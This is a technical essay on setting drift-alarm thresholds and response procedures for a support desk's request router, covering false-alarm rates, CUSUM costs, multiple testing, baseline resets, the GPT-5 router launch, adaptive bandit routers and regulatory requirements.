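Suppose a real change begins in one week of 100, and the desk runs a weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. In 1,000 weeks there are ten changes, and the test catches eight of them in the week they begin. It also raises about 50 false alarms in the other 990 weeks, so 14% of its alarms are real. A stricter threshold with a 0.5% false-alarm rate and 60% power gives six real alarms and about five false ones, so 55% are real.

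The general rule is

odds that an alarm is real = odds of a change × power / false-alarm rate.

Before testing, the odds of a change are 1 to 99 in both cases. An alarm multiplies those odds by 16 under the lenient test and by 120 under the strict one.

The stricter test's lower power is also less of a drawback than it seems, because a lasting change missed one week can be caught the next. The average wait for an alarm rises from 1.25 weeks to 1.67, or by about three days.

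An alarm is more trustworthy when a real change is more likely. If the router's vendor has just released an update, the chance of a real change that week may be one in four, and 84% of even the lenient test's alarms would then be correct. In ordinary weeks, the person on call investigates six false alarms for every real one. There is a 22% chance that ten alarms in a row are all false, after which most people would stop checking alarms closely.

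### Alarm fatigue

False alarms were the most common complaint about monitoring data quality in the interviews with machine-learning engineers behind *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022). Many teams had put alerts on every input and output of a model, so at least one was likely to go off by chance. One engineer said that about 90% of alerts needed no immediate action and that people typically ignored most of them. Some teams silenced alerts, at the risk of missing real drops in performance. Another engineer said alerting software was easy to build, but "no one knows how to set those predicate values", meaning the limits that trigger the alerts.

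*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, lists finding a principled balance between sensitivity and false alarms as an open problem. Fifteen of the sources reported trouble with thresholds or the quality of alerts. Only nine of the 78 sources that presented a tool or method evaluated it in live production, so there is little evidence on how any threshold affects the people who answer the alarms. Another review, *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), reports that repeated alerts that require no action can lead teams to ignore or disable monitoring.

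Medicine has more data, because hospital software constantly warns doctors about drug interactions, allergies and overdue tests. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts sent to 112 clinicians in and around New York. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts. The acceptance rate for reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

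These are correlations across clinicians, so they do not prove that more reminders cause people to ignore them. Simple overload also does not explain why clinicians who received more drug alerts accepted more reminders, or why acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. The clearest practical lesson is to avoid repeats, so if a fault lasts a week, the desk's monitor should raise one alarm rather than one each day.

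Counting dismissed alerts is a poor way to measure alert fatigue. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. Some had stopped noticing certain alerts, others dismissed them after recognising a keyword, and others were tired from working out what the alerts meant. Some alerts were useful even though doctors dismissed them quickly, because they prompted a moment's thought. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* also makes the point that overriding an alert can be a justified clinical decision. The desk's operators would learn more by recording whether each investigation found a real change.

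The desk's operators are unlikely to be overloaded by alerts, since they may see a few a year, compared with the dozens a day that a hospital doctor may see. But they can still learn to distrust a monitor that is usually wrong.

### A threshold from costs

The operators can choose the CUSUM threshold h by adding up the costs of false alarms and of delay. Four numbers are needed:

- C, the cost of a false alarm;
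- λ, the number of real changes per request;
- d, the harm per request while a change goes undetected;
- I, the average evidence per request after the change, as defined in the previous section.

A threshold of h guarantees an average run length of at least e^h requests, so there are at most e^(−h) false alarms per request. After a real change, the alarm takes about h/I requests, and each of them adds a harm of d. The long-run cost per request is therefore about

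C·e^(−h) + λ·d·h/I.

Raising h makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The total is lowest where the two effects balance, which gives

h = ln(C·I / (λ·d)).

Suppose a false alarm costs $5,000 in staff time, a real change happens once per million requests (every 100 days), and an undetected rise to 15% does $10 of harm per request. With I = 0.0122, the best threshold is ln(6,100,000), or about 15.6, and detecting the change takes about 1,280 requests, or three hours. If a false alarm cost ten times as much, detection at the new best threshold would take only about 190 more requests. The operators can therefore add a generous allowance for lost trust to C, the cost of a false alarm, without making the monitor much slower.

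At a threshold of 15.6, at least 86% of alarms are real, since there is at most one false alarm per 6.1 million requests and one real change per million. The 86% figure does not depend on λ, because the best threshold rises as real changes become rarer.

Small changes can do more harm than large ones because they take longer to detect. If harm is proportional to the size of the change, an undetected rise to 11% costs $2 per request. Even at the best threshold for that rise, 14.1, the alarm takes about 26,000 requests, and the harm by then is about $52,000. A rise to 15% does $12,800 of harm before its alarm.

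### Shiryaev's formulation

This way of setting a threshold goes back to the mathematician Albert Shiryaev, who in the 1960s treated the time of the change as random. *On the Informativeness of Measurements in Shiryaev's Bayesian Quickest Change Detection* (2019) defines the quantity to minimise as the probability of a false alarm plus a penalty times the average delay. For the desk, the penalty is d/C, or 0.002 per request.

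After each observation, Shiryaev's rule calculates the probability that the change has already happened, and raises an alarm when that probability passes a threshold. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) explains that this rule is exactly optimal if a change that has not yet happened is equally likely to happen at each step. A threshold of 90% then limits the probability of a false alarm to 10%.

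The method needs a probability distribution for the time of the change. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) points out that the probability of a false alarm is not well defined without one, so users of CUSUM work with the average run length instead. The formula for h combines the two approaches by using CUSUM's average run length with an assumed rate of real changes.

The formula also relies on several approximations. The most important is that it uses e^(−h) as the rate of false alarms, when e^(−h) is only an upper limit on that rate. If requests are independent, the desk's actual rate is about 110 times lower, and using it would reduce the best threshold to about 10.9 and the delay to about 890 requests. The delay estimate h/I ignores random variation and applies only to the size of change for which the operators chose the weights. The formula also assumes that harm builds up at a steady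 rate and that changes are far apart.

### When the rate and the harm are guesses

One objection is that nobody knows λ or d. A new desk has no history of real changes, and pricing a bad answer is partly a matter of opinion, so a precise formula could make guesses look like measurements.

The logarithm makes the threshold less sensitive to them than one might expect. The table shows what happens if the operators set the threshold at 15.6 but their guess for λ·d is wrong.

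| True λ·d compared with the guess | Best threshold | Delay at best threshold | Extra cost of using 15.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 11.0 | 900 requests | $2,950 a day |
| 10 times | 13.3 | 1,090 requests | $115 a day |
| Correct | 15.6 | 1,280 requests | None |
| One tenth | 17.9 | 1,470 requests | $5 a day |
| One hundredth | 20.2 | 1,650 requests | $8 a day |

If operators misjudge the frequency or harm of real changes by a factor of 100 in either direction, the best delay changes by less than 0.07 days. Overestimating them wastes a few dollars a day on false alarms, but a large underestimate causes unnecessary delay, which is expensive.

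Operators who are unsure of λ·d should therefore use the average of its plausible values, which depends mostly on the high ones. If the true value is equally likely to be a tenth of their guess, equal to it or ten times as large, the average is 3.7 times the guess. Using this average lowers the best threshold from 15.6 to 14.3.

The harm of $10 per request is an input to the calculation, so it has to be justified separately. A rise from 10% to 15% changes the route of one request in 20, so $10 averaged over all requests is $200 for each request that changes route. That may be reasonable if customers with urgent problems leave because the queue is too long, but it is far too high if the only harm is a few minutes of staff time.

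### Missed and needless escalations

Rises and falls in the share of requests escalated to a person rarely do equal harm. Suppose the share is normally 10%, a needless escalation costs $5 in staff time, and failing to escalate a request that needed a person costs the company $200. A faulty update that raises the share to 15% by adding needless escalations then costs an average of $0.25 per request. If the update instead lowers the share to 5% by withholding needed escalations, it costs an average of $10 per request.

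| Change in share | Harm per request | Best threshold | Delay | Harm before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 15% | $0.25 | 19.3 | 1,580 requests | $395 |
| 10% to 5% | $10 | 15.9 | 950 requests | $9,500 |

The CUSUMs for rises and for falls should therefore have separate thresholds. Using a single symmetrical limit, such as 90 escalations above or below 1,000, means treating a wasted hour of staff time and a neglected customer as equally bad. Even with equal thresholds, the delays would differ, because a fall from 10% to 5% provides more evidence per request than a rise to 15%.

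The kind of harm cannot always be inferred from whether the share rises or falls, though. In the earlier example where the share rose to 15% because twice as many customers needed a person, the number who failed to reach one also rose by 94 a day. At $200 each, that comes to $1.88 per request, over seven times the harm from the needless escalations. An operator who assumes that every rise causes only needless escalations will set the threshold for rises too high. Since the cause is unknown before the alarm, d should be an average over the likely causes, counting only harm that the operators could prevent by knowing about the change.

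### Many segments

Monitoring each kind of request separately multiplies the number of tests. If the desk tests 20 segments every week at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance each week of at least one false alarm even if nothing has changed.

A Bonferroni correction lowers the level for each segment to 5%/20, or 0.25%. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a less strict method in 1995. It limits the false-discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms raised at once. The operators rank the segments from smallest to largest p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if nothing has changed. They compare the first p-value with 0.25%, the second with 0.5%, and so on in steps of 0.25%. They then find the last p-value within its limit and raise an alarm for that segment and all those ranked before it.

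| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | False-discovery limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 0.25% | 0.75% |
| 4 | 0.9% | 0.25% | 1% |
| 5 | 2% | 0.25% | 1.25% |

If the other 15 p-values are above 5%, Bonferroni raises one alarm and false-discovery control raises four. False-discovery control is better suited to a fault that affects several segments, such as truncated messages.

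A weekly false-discovery rate of 5% does not guarantee that 95% of the year's alarms are real. In a week when no segment has changed, every alarm is false, and both methods can raise one with a probability of up to 5%. If a real change occurs in one week of 100, there may be five weeks with only false alarms for every week with a real alarm. The base rate matters as much with 20 segments as with one, and the operators may need a weekly level of 0.5% or less.

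Small groups lose most of their protection under either method. Suppose 100 requests a week are in Portuguese, and a fault halves their escalation rate from 10% to 5%. Without a correction, a test for falls at the 5% level raises an alarm if four or fewer of these requests reach a person, which catches the fault in 44% of weeks. With Bonferroni, the limit drops to two and the test catches the fault in 12% of weeks, so the average wait for an alarm grows from just over two weeks to more than eight. In a segment of 1,000 requests a week, the test would catch the same fault over 99% of the time with or without the correction.

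False-discovery control makes a fault affecting Portuguese speakers easier to detect only if other segments show changes too. When theirs is the only segment with a fault, its p-value usually has to fall below 0.25%, the same limit as with Bonferroni. A fault that harms only a small group is therefore the hardest kind to detect, and correcting for many tests makes it harder.

The operators can avoid this by dividing the allowance unequally. If they reserve 2.5% for the Portuguese segment and share the other 2.5% among the remaining 19, the overall risk of a false alarm is still at most 5%. The power for the Portuguese segment returns to 44%, and a segment of 1,000 requests still has over 99%. They have to choose which segments get a larger allowance before seeing the results, because otherwise they could give it to whichever segment looks unusual.

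Separate segments also produce several alarms for one fault. Naveed and colleagues list merging related alarms as a problem that existing tools have not solved.

### Thresholds that adjust themselves

All the thresholds described so far stay fixed until somebody changes them. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination*, argue that thresholds should change automatically as the data change. They study models that retrain themselves after each alarm, and judge a threshold by the model's accuracy over the whole stream of data. By this standard, catching every change immediately is not always best. If a change lasts for only one case, retraining for it and then retraining back can do more harm than ignoring it.

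Lu and colleagues' main theorem is that the best sequence of thresholds that can change over time is at least as good as the best fixed threshold. This is true almost by definition, since a fixed threshold is a sequence that never changes. In the proof, they divide the data into segments and choose the best threshold for each in hindsight, so the theorem does not show that an algorithm can find good thresholds without knowing the future.

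After each alarm, their algorithm, Dynamic Threshold Determination, runs three versions of the model side by side on the next few batches of data and adjusts the threshold according to which version is most accurate.

| Most accurate version | Interpretation | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained on the batch before the alarm | The alarm came too late | Lowered to the previous batch's statistic |
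| Retrained on the batch that caused the alarm | The alarm came at the right time | Unchanged |
| Not retrained | The alarm was false | Raised to just above the statistic that caused the alarm |

Lu and colleagues added the changing-threshold algorithm to existing detectors and tested them on real and synthetic data. Accuracy improved in most comparisons. On flight-delay data, with a simple classifier that learned from every batch, the algorithm cut one detector's alarms from 36 to three and raised the classifier's accuracy from 48.6% to 58.3%. When the classifier learned only after an alarm, the gain with the same detector was about one percentage point. The algorithm reduced accuracy in some cases, including a drop from 55.6% to 52.2% with another detector on the same flight data.

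The existing detectors used the thresholds from their original papers, so the experiments compare thresholds that change with fixed defaults. They do not show how well a fixed threshold tuned to each dataset would perform. The algorithm also needs the correct answer for every case soon after the decision, but the support desk has correct answers only for the requests it audits.

A more basic difference is that the alarms serve different purposes. For a model that retrains itself, an alarm is useful if retraining improves accuracy. At the desk, an alarm prompts people to consider re-evaluating the router, which can be useful even if the old router is better than a hastily retrained one. Suppose the desk's alarm triggers when daily escalations exceed the usual 1,000 by more than 90, and an outage causes an excess of 150. If the old router does best over the next few days, the algorithm will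 raise the limit from 90 to just above 150. A lasting rise in the escalation rate to 11% would then trigger an alarm on about 5% of days instead of more than 60%, and the average delay would grow from less than two days to more than two weeks.

A threshold fixed in advance avoids this. Anybody with the logs can recompute the statistic and check whether the monitor should have raised an alarm. The guarantees for the average run length also remain valid, but they would need a new proof if the threshold moved in response to earlier alarms. And the people who would have to carry out a re-evaluation cannot quietly loosen the threshold to avoid the work. Some of the engineers in *Operationalizing Machine Learning* used minimum standards of this kind, and treated any model whose performance fell below the agreed level as broken.

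Fixed thresholds can also be wrong for years, and the many ignored alerts in the same interviews show that this is a real problem. The desk can combine the two approaches by fixing the rule for setting the threshold instead of the number itself. For example, the operators could decide in advance to use a lower threshold for two weeks after every update, when a real change is more likely. They could also use an algorithm to suggest new thresholds, with a person approving and recording each change. For a monitor that triggers human checks, this is safer than automatic adjustment, although no experiment has compared the two for routers.

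### Warnings below the alarm threshold

Some monitors have two thresholds, one for a warning and one for a full alarm. Lu and colleagues mention a 2004 detector, DDM, whose second threshold confirms the change. Hospitals have tried something similar with tiered alerts. According to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, single-site studies have shown that tiers are feasible, which is weaker evidence than showing that they reduce fatigue.

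The desk could set a warning at a CUSUM value of 9.2 and the full alarm at 15.6. After a rise to 15%, the warning would come more than an hour before the alarm. With a false warning about every 110 days and a real change every 100 days, about half the warnings would be real. That is enough to justify a quick check, but not a re-evaluation that takes several days.

A weekly test can work in the same way. One alarm from the lenient test at the start of this section has a 14% chance of being real. If the test raises another alarm the following week, on new data, the chance rises to 72%. The operators could treat a single alarm as a warning and two in a row as a full alarm, though they would have to wait at least one more week for the full alarm.

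This works only if a warning takes little effort to answer. If the staff investigate every warning as thoroughly as an alarm, they have in effect lowered the alarm threshold, and the false alarms will return.

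## What an alarm should start, and when the baseline is replaced

When the support desk's full alarm goes off, the operators have to decide how much work to do in response. An investigation looks for why the monitoring statistic moved. A re-evaluation tests whether the router's decisions are still good enough. Retraining changes the router by fitting it to new data, and rollback replaces it with an earlier version.

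Investigation, re-evaluation, retraining and rollback are not interchangeable. An investigation may find the cause of a change without showing whether the new routing is acceptable. Retraining without a re-evaluation replaces a router that was judged acceptable with one that nobody has evaluated. Rollback restores a router that passed its tests on the old traffic and with the old models behind the routes, so it will not help if the assistant has got worse at refunds.

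Rollback can still be the right first step. If urgent requests stop reaching the staff a few minutes after an update, the operators should restore the old version and look for the cause afterwards. In less urgent cases, they can start with the check that takes the least work and go on to others only if the cause is still unclear.

### From a quick check to a full evaluation

Suppose the alarm goes off because the share of escalated requests has risen from 10% to 12%, and the desk's limit for unacceptable answers from the assistant is 6%. The staff times in the table are rough estimates that assume five minutes per audited answer.

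| Step | Staff time | Result that ends the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Check the logs and recent releases | Half an hour | The logs were wrong and the corrected share is normal |
| Split the change into a traffic part and a rule part | One hour | Only the traffic changed, and the expected error rate is within the limit |
| Run the probe set and read the probes that changed route | Two hours | The changes match those of an update the operators had already evaluated |
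| Audit 500 of the assistant's answers | 42 hours | The error rate is clearly below the limit |
| Re-evaluate the router in full | 120 hours | The operators accept the router or decide to change it |

Suppose the desk has ten alarms in a year, of which seven reach the split, five reach the probe set, three need an audit and one needs a full re-evaluation. The operators then spend about 270 hours on them, compared with 1,200 if every alarm led to a full re-evaluation.

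Logging faults come first because they are common and easy to rule out. If the log loses 1,667 of the 9,000 requests the assistant handled itself, the 1,000 escalations rise from 10% of 10,000 logged requests to 12% of 8,333. The staff's ticket system still shows 1,000 cases, so comparing it with the log reveals the fault. A recent release is weaker evidence because, if the desk releases something every week, about two in seven false alarms will come within two days of a release by coincidence. A recent release suggests where to look, but the remaining checks are still needed.

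While the operators check the logs, they should use new requests to test whether the alarm was real. The data that triggered it are biased, because the monitor selected them for being extreme. Suppose the true share has risen only from 10% to 10.2%, or 1,020 escalations a day, and the alarm goes off above 1,060. The days that trigger an alarm then average about 1,074 escalations, so the rise looks almost four times as large as it is. The next day's count doesn't have this bias. If the share really is 12%, a test of the next 10,000 requests at the 1% level will almost certainly confirm the alarm. If half of all alarms are real rises of this size, about 99% of the confirmed ones are. An operator who looks for the cause by searching 20 segments for the one that changed most should also check that segment again on new requests.

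Next comes the split into a traffic part and a rule part. A traffic change doesn't automatically mean that all is well, because the router may now receive more of the cases it handles badly. The operators can estimate the effect from their last evaluation. Suppose the assistant got 2.9% of its account requests and 10% of its technical requests wrong, which gave the overall error rate of 4%. A rise in technical requests from 20% to 28% of the traffic is enough to push the escalation share to 12%. The assistant now handles 6,840 account requests and 1,960 technical ones, so the expected error rate is

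(6,840 × 0.029 + 1,960 × 0.10) / 8,800 ≈ 4.5%.

This is below the 6% limit, so the operators can end the sequence with a message to whoever plans the staff's shifts. The calculation assumes that the assistant's error rate for each kind of request has not changed. If the growth comes from questions about a new product, there is no old error rate to use, and the operators should go straight to an audit.

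If the split shows a rule part, the probe set can confirm it. If no probe changes route, the mix within a segment has probably shifted, and the operators should repeat the split with finer segments. If some probes do change route, the operators compare the changes with those they saw when testing the latest update. Unexpected changes call for an audit or a rollback. LiteLLM recommends a similar order to customers trying out a new classifier, advising them to inspect which tier it chooses for each prompt before comparing the answers. It also advises them to freeze the scoring rules and labels beforehand, and to report disagreement separately from correctness.

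An audit that finds nothing alarming is a good reason to end the sequence only if the audit is large enough. If auditors reject 20 of 500 answers, the operators can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 5.8%. If they reject two of 50, the measured rate is also 4%, but the true rate could be as high as 12%. When two versions of a router are available, paired comparisons need fewer cases. LiteLLM's shadow evaluations make such comparisons by sending sampled requests from its customers through every configuration under test, so differences in traffic cannot explain differences in quality and cost.

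The full re-evaluation also has to cover cases that a random sample rarely contains. Microsoft (2026) published an open-source repository for evaluating its model router, which chooses among 28 models. The developer notes mention two weaknesses that an average over ordinary prompts could miss. The router accepts images but ignores them when choosing a model, and a very long prompt succeeds only if the router happens to pick a model that can handle it.

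### Scheduled reviews as a backstop

Some operators instead re-evaluate on fixed dates, such as every quarter. A fault that begins at a random time then goes unnoticed for about 45 days on average. In the earlier example where needless escalations cost $0.25 per request, this delay costs about $112,500, compared with $395 before the CUSUM raises its alarm.

But alarms miss changes that no monitor measures and changes too small to pass a threshold. A broken monitor raises no alarms either, so a year without alarms may mean that the router is stable or that a data feed failed. The standard for correct routing can also change while the data stay the same. If the company decides that every cancellation must reach a person, the existing routing of cancellations becomes wrong without any change in the monitored statistics.

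A schedule limits how long such problems can last. To choose the interval, let E be the cost of a re-evaluation, u the number of harmful changes per day that the monitors miss, and k the harm each one does per day. With a review every T days, a missed change lasts T/2 days on average, so the cost per day is

E/T + u·k·T/2,

which is lowest at

T = √(2E / (u·k)).

If a re-evaluation costs $9,000, the monitors miss one harmful change every two years, and each missed change does $500 of harm a day, the best interval between re-evaluations is about 160 days. The formula assumes that a re-evaluation finds every change the monitors missed. It is also more sensitive to bad guesses than the formula for the CUSUM threshold, because it contains a square root instead of a logarithm. If u·k is really 100 times as large, the best interval is 16 days. A desk that knows little about its missed changes should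 therefore start with frequent re-evaluations and space them out when several in a row find nothing.

There is no accepted standard for the interval. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, lists the best monitoring cadence among the field's open questions.

### Slow creep

Comparing each week with the one before misses slow drift for the same reason as the day-to-day comparison described earlier. Suppose the desk's escalation share rises by 0.1 percentage points a week, from 10% to 15% over 50 weeks. With 70,000 requests a week, the difference between consecutive weeks has a standard error of about 0.16 points. A test at the 1% level would therefore raise only about one alarm in the 50 weeks, and that alarm would be hard to tell from a false one.

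A rolling baseline, which operators keep recalculating from recent data, makes the monitor sensitive to the speed of a change but not to its total size. If a metric drifts steadily by 0.1 points a week and the baseline is the average of the previous four weeks, the baseline lags the current week by an average of two and a half weeks. The difference between them therefore settles at 0.25 points, however far the metric drifts in total.

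| Baseline | Difference after 10 weeks | Difference after 50 weeks | Chance of an alarm in week 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous week | 0.1 points | 0.1 points | About 2% |
| Previous four weeks | 0.25 points | 0.25 points | About 18% |
| Fixed, 300,000 requests | 1 point | 5 points | Practically 100% |

The four-week baseline would catch this drift fairly soon, but it would usually miss a drift half as fast. If the share instead jumps to 12% and stays there, the baseline reaches 12% a month later and the alarms stop, even if nobody has investigated them. With a fixed baseline, the slow rise usually triggers an alarm in the third or fourth week, and the alarm continues until somebody deals with it.

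That persistence is a nuisance when the change is legitimate. A company that has moved permanently into more technical products will never return to a 10% share, and a monitor that is always in alarm cannot signal anything new. The desk can use both a rolling baseline, to detect sudden faults against current conditions, and a fixed one, to detect slow drift.

Creep can also come from the operators' own updates. Suppose each of 20 updates changes the route of 0.5% of requests, and the operators compare each version only with the one before. Each comparison shows only a small change, but the last version may differ from the first on up to 10% of requests, or fewer if some changes cancel out. Comparing every new version with the last one that passed a full evaluation shows the total change since that evaluation.

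### Who may reset the baseline

A baseline has to come from a period that the operators judged acceptable, so a new baseline requires a new evaluation. This holds even when the operators know why the share rose, because the cause may be a fault.

The person on call has an interest in ending an alarm, and the team that released an update has an interest in declaring its effects normal, so neither should be able to replace the baseline alone. The person responsible for the quality of the service should decide. At the support desk, that person should see an audit of recent answers with an error rate clearly below the limit, results for the smaller segments, and an explanation for the change, confirmed by fresh data. The record should contain the dates of the new baseline, the versions of the router and the models, the measured error rate and the name of the person who approved it. Operators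 should also keep the old baselines so that a later reviewer can see how far the share has moved over several years.

The limit on errors should stay fixed when the baseline is replaced. Suppose the desk tolerates an error rate one point above the baseline, and resets the baseline whenever a review finds the rate within that tolerance. The accepted rate can then climb from 4% to 7% in three reviews, even though the router passes each one. An absolute limit of 6% prevents this. Anyone who wants to raise that limit has to argue that customers can tolerate more wrong answers, which is a separate question from whether the router has drifted.

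### Planned changes and the GPT-5 router

A planned update will often trigger an alarm. Predicting the update's effect is safer than turning the monitor off for a few days. If the old version of the desk's router escalated 1,000 of yesterday's 10,000 requests and the new version would have escalated 1,150, the operators can use 11.5% as a provisional baseline. A live escalation share of 13% should then raise an alarm, even though the operators expected some increase. The provisional figure becomes the new baseline only after an evaluation.

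The launch of GPT-5 shows how hard it is to set a new baseline when several things change at once. The router broke down on the first day. According to Altman's post the next day (reproduced in Willison, 2025), OpenAI was also deliberately changing the decision boundary and still rolling the model out to more users. Data from that week could not have served as a baseline, because these changes overlapped with the fault and its repair.

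User complaints did not isolate the fault either. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* attributes the poor reception partly to misrouted queries and partly to the fast model, which was much less of an advance than the reasoning model. Repairing the switcher could fix only the misrouting.

Altman said soon after the launch that the router had raised the share of users using reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus users. For Plus users, this gives a population stability index of 0.24, which still counts as a moderate change under the banking convention. The earlier figures were an imperfect baseline for the router, because users then picked models from a menu. The increase also does not show how many of the additional users got better answers.

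OpenAI later withdrew the router from the free and cheapest plans for reasons that went beyond answer quality. According to The Decoder, which draws on reporting by WIRED, a person familiar with the matter said that the router had reduced the number of daily users because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. OpenAI said that these users preferred the standard chat experience. The extra reasoning was also expensive. A re-evaluation of answer quality alone would have missed the waiting time and the cost, so operators need to decide in advance which consequences to assess.

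The withdrawal also removed a safety feature, since the router had sent conversations with signs of psychological distress to models better suited to them. OpenAI justified this by saying the new default model, GPT-5.2 Instant, scored better on safety benchmarks. That may be a good reason, but benchmark scores do not show how the model handles the conversations the router used to send elsewhere. A shadow audit comparing both models' answers on such conversations would give more direct evidence. Monitoring route shares could have shown only that the safety route fell to zero, as OpenAI intended.

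### Routers that adapt by design

Some routers change their own rule after every request. Taberner-Miller (2026), in *ParetoBandit*, describes a router that learns from the results of its own choices. For each request, it gives every model a score:

predicted quality + bonus for uncertainty − penalty for cost.

The bonus makes the router occasionally try models it has little data on, and the penalty rises when recent spending exceeds the operator's budget. After each answer, the router updates its prediction for the model it used. Each request multiplies the weight of older observations by 0.997, so an observation keeps about 37% of its weight after 333 requests and about 5% after 1,000.

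Taberner-Miller tested how the router responds when a model gets worse without warning. All three models performed normally for the first 608 prompts. For the next 608, Mistral-Large's quality score dropped by about 18% while its price stayed the same. With a medium budget, the router cut Mistral-Large's share of prompts from 71% to 50%. When the model returned to normal for the final 608 prompts, its share rose only to 54%, and average quality recovered to 97.5% of its original level. Without a budget limit, quality hardly changed during the fault, but the router sent more prompts to an expensive model and costs rose by 24%. Operators who monitor only quality or only cost could therefore miss such a fault.

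With a fixed router, route shares don't change when outcomes do. Here the share fell by 21 points, more than ten times the sampling noise for 608 requests, so route shares can show that a model has got worse. But they can also shift for other reasons. In another of Taberner-Miller's experiments, a price cut for one model moved traffic towards it, as it should have.

Rule changes are normal in such a router, so a change alone does not count as drift. The operators evaluated a way of learning, and drift means that its results no longer meet the standard they accepted. At the support desk's pace, 333 requests take 48 minutes, and after a day the router retains almost none of the data from the evaluation. Its memory is in effect a very short rolling baseline, which helps it recover from sudden faults but gives it no record of what was once acceptable. Taberner-Miller found that tuning only for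 stable conditions favoured no forgetting, and that a setting chosen to handle failures as well lowered performance in stable conditions by only about 0.08%.

The router also depends on its source of feedback. In the experiments, another language model scored every answer before the test began. If the desk relied on its 90 human audits a day, only about three of the last 333 requests would have feedback. The desk would need an automated judge, and if that judge approves answers based on an outdated refund policy, the router will learn to prefer the model that gives them. Taberner-Miller lists noisy, sparse human feedback as untested and live deployment as the next step.

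For an adaptive router, an outside check should therefore follow when

- the error rate in random human audits passes the fixed limit;
- the automated judge and the human auditors disagree more often than they did at the evaluation;
- a route share leaves the range that the evaluation covered;
- somebody changes the judge, the budget, the rate of forgetting or the set of models.

Probe sets remain useful if the operators keep the router from learning from them. A single changed route means little, but running the probes through each night's saved version shows how quickly the routing rule is changing. A night with 40 changes would be worth investigating after months of about five a night.

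### Official requirements in December 2026

Neither the EU's AI Act, the US rules for medical devices nor NIST's work on monitoring sets a general numerical threshold for drift.

The AI Act's monitoring duty applies to providers of high-risk systems. These include routers that classify emergency calls or sort emergency patients, but normally not one that serves a shop's support desk. Under *Article 72*, providers must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, in proportion to its risks. Where relevant, they must also analyse how it interacts with other AI systems, which for a router could include the models it routes to. The article sets no limit on error rates or route shares, and leaves the details to a monitoring plan that each provider writes.

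The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation of July 2026, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, including emergency calls, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to adopt guidance and a template for the monitoring plan. Most systems in use before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

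The Act also requires a new conformity assessment, the formal check that a high-risk system meets the requirements, after a "substantial modification". This is a change after release that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Changes the provider specified in advance do not count, even if the system makes them itself by continuing to learn. An operator could therefore have a range of cut-offs assessed at the start and later move within it. A change in traffic alone does not modify the system, even if it makes the router get many more cases wrong, so only the monitoring duty would reveal it.

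It is still unclear how large an unplanned change must be to count as a substantial modification. *Article 96* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the Commission to issue guidelines on the subject. The AI Office, the Commission's body for enforcing the Act, was still working on them in June, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE.

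In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a similar idea for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan describing future changes to the device's software, the tests each change must pass, and the risks involved. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer may make those changes without a new application. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance on such plans for AI, manufacturers propose the pass marks for their own devices. A system that moves urgent scans to the front of a hospital's queue could thus have a binding numerical limit, but one proposed by its manufacturer.

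NIST's report imposes no duties. Rao and colleagues based it on a review of 87 papers and three workshops in 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They found wide agreement that operators should monitor AI systems after deployment. However, they describe best practices and validated methods as "nascent" and list drift detection among the unsolved problems. Workshop participants repeatedly asked for more guidance on methods.
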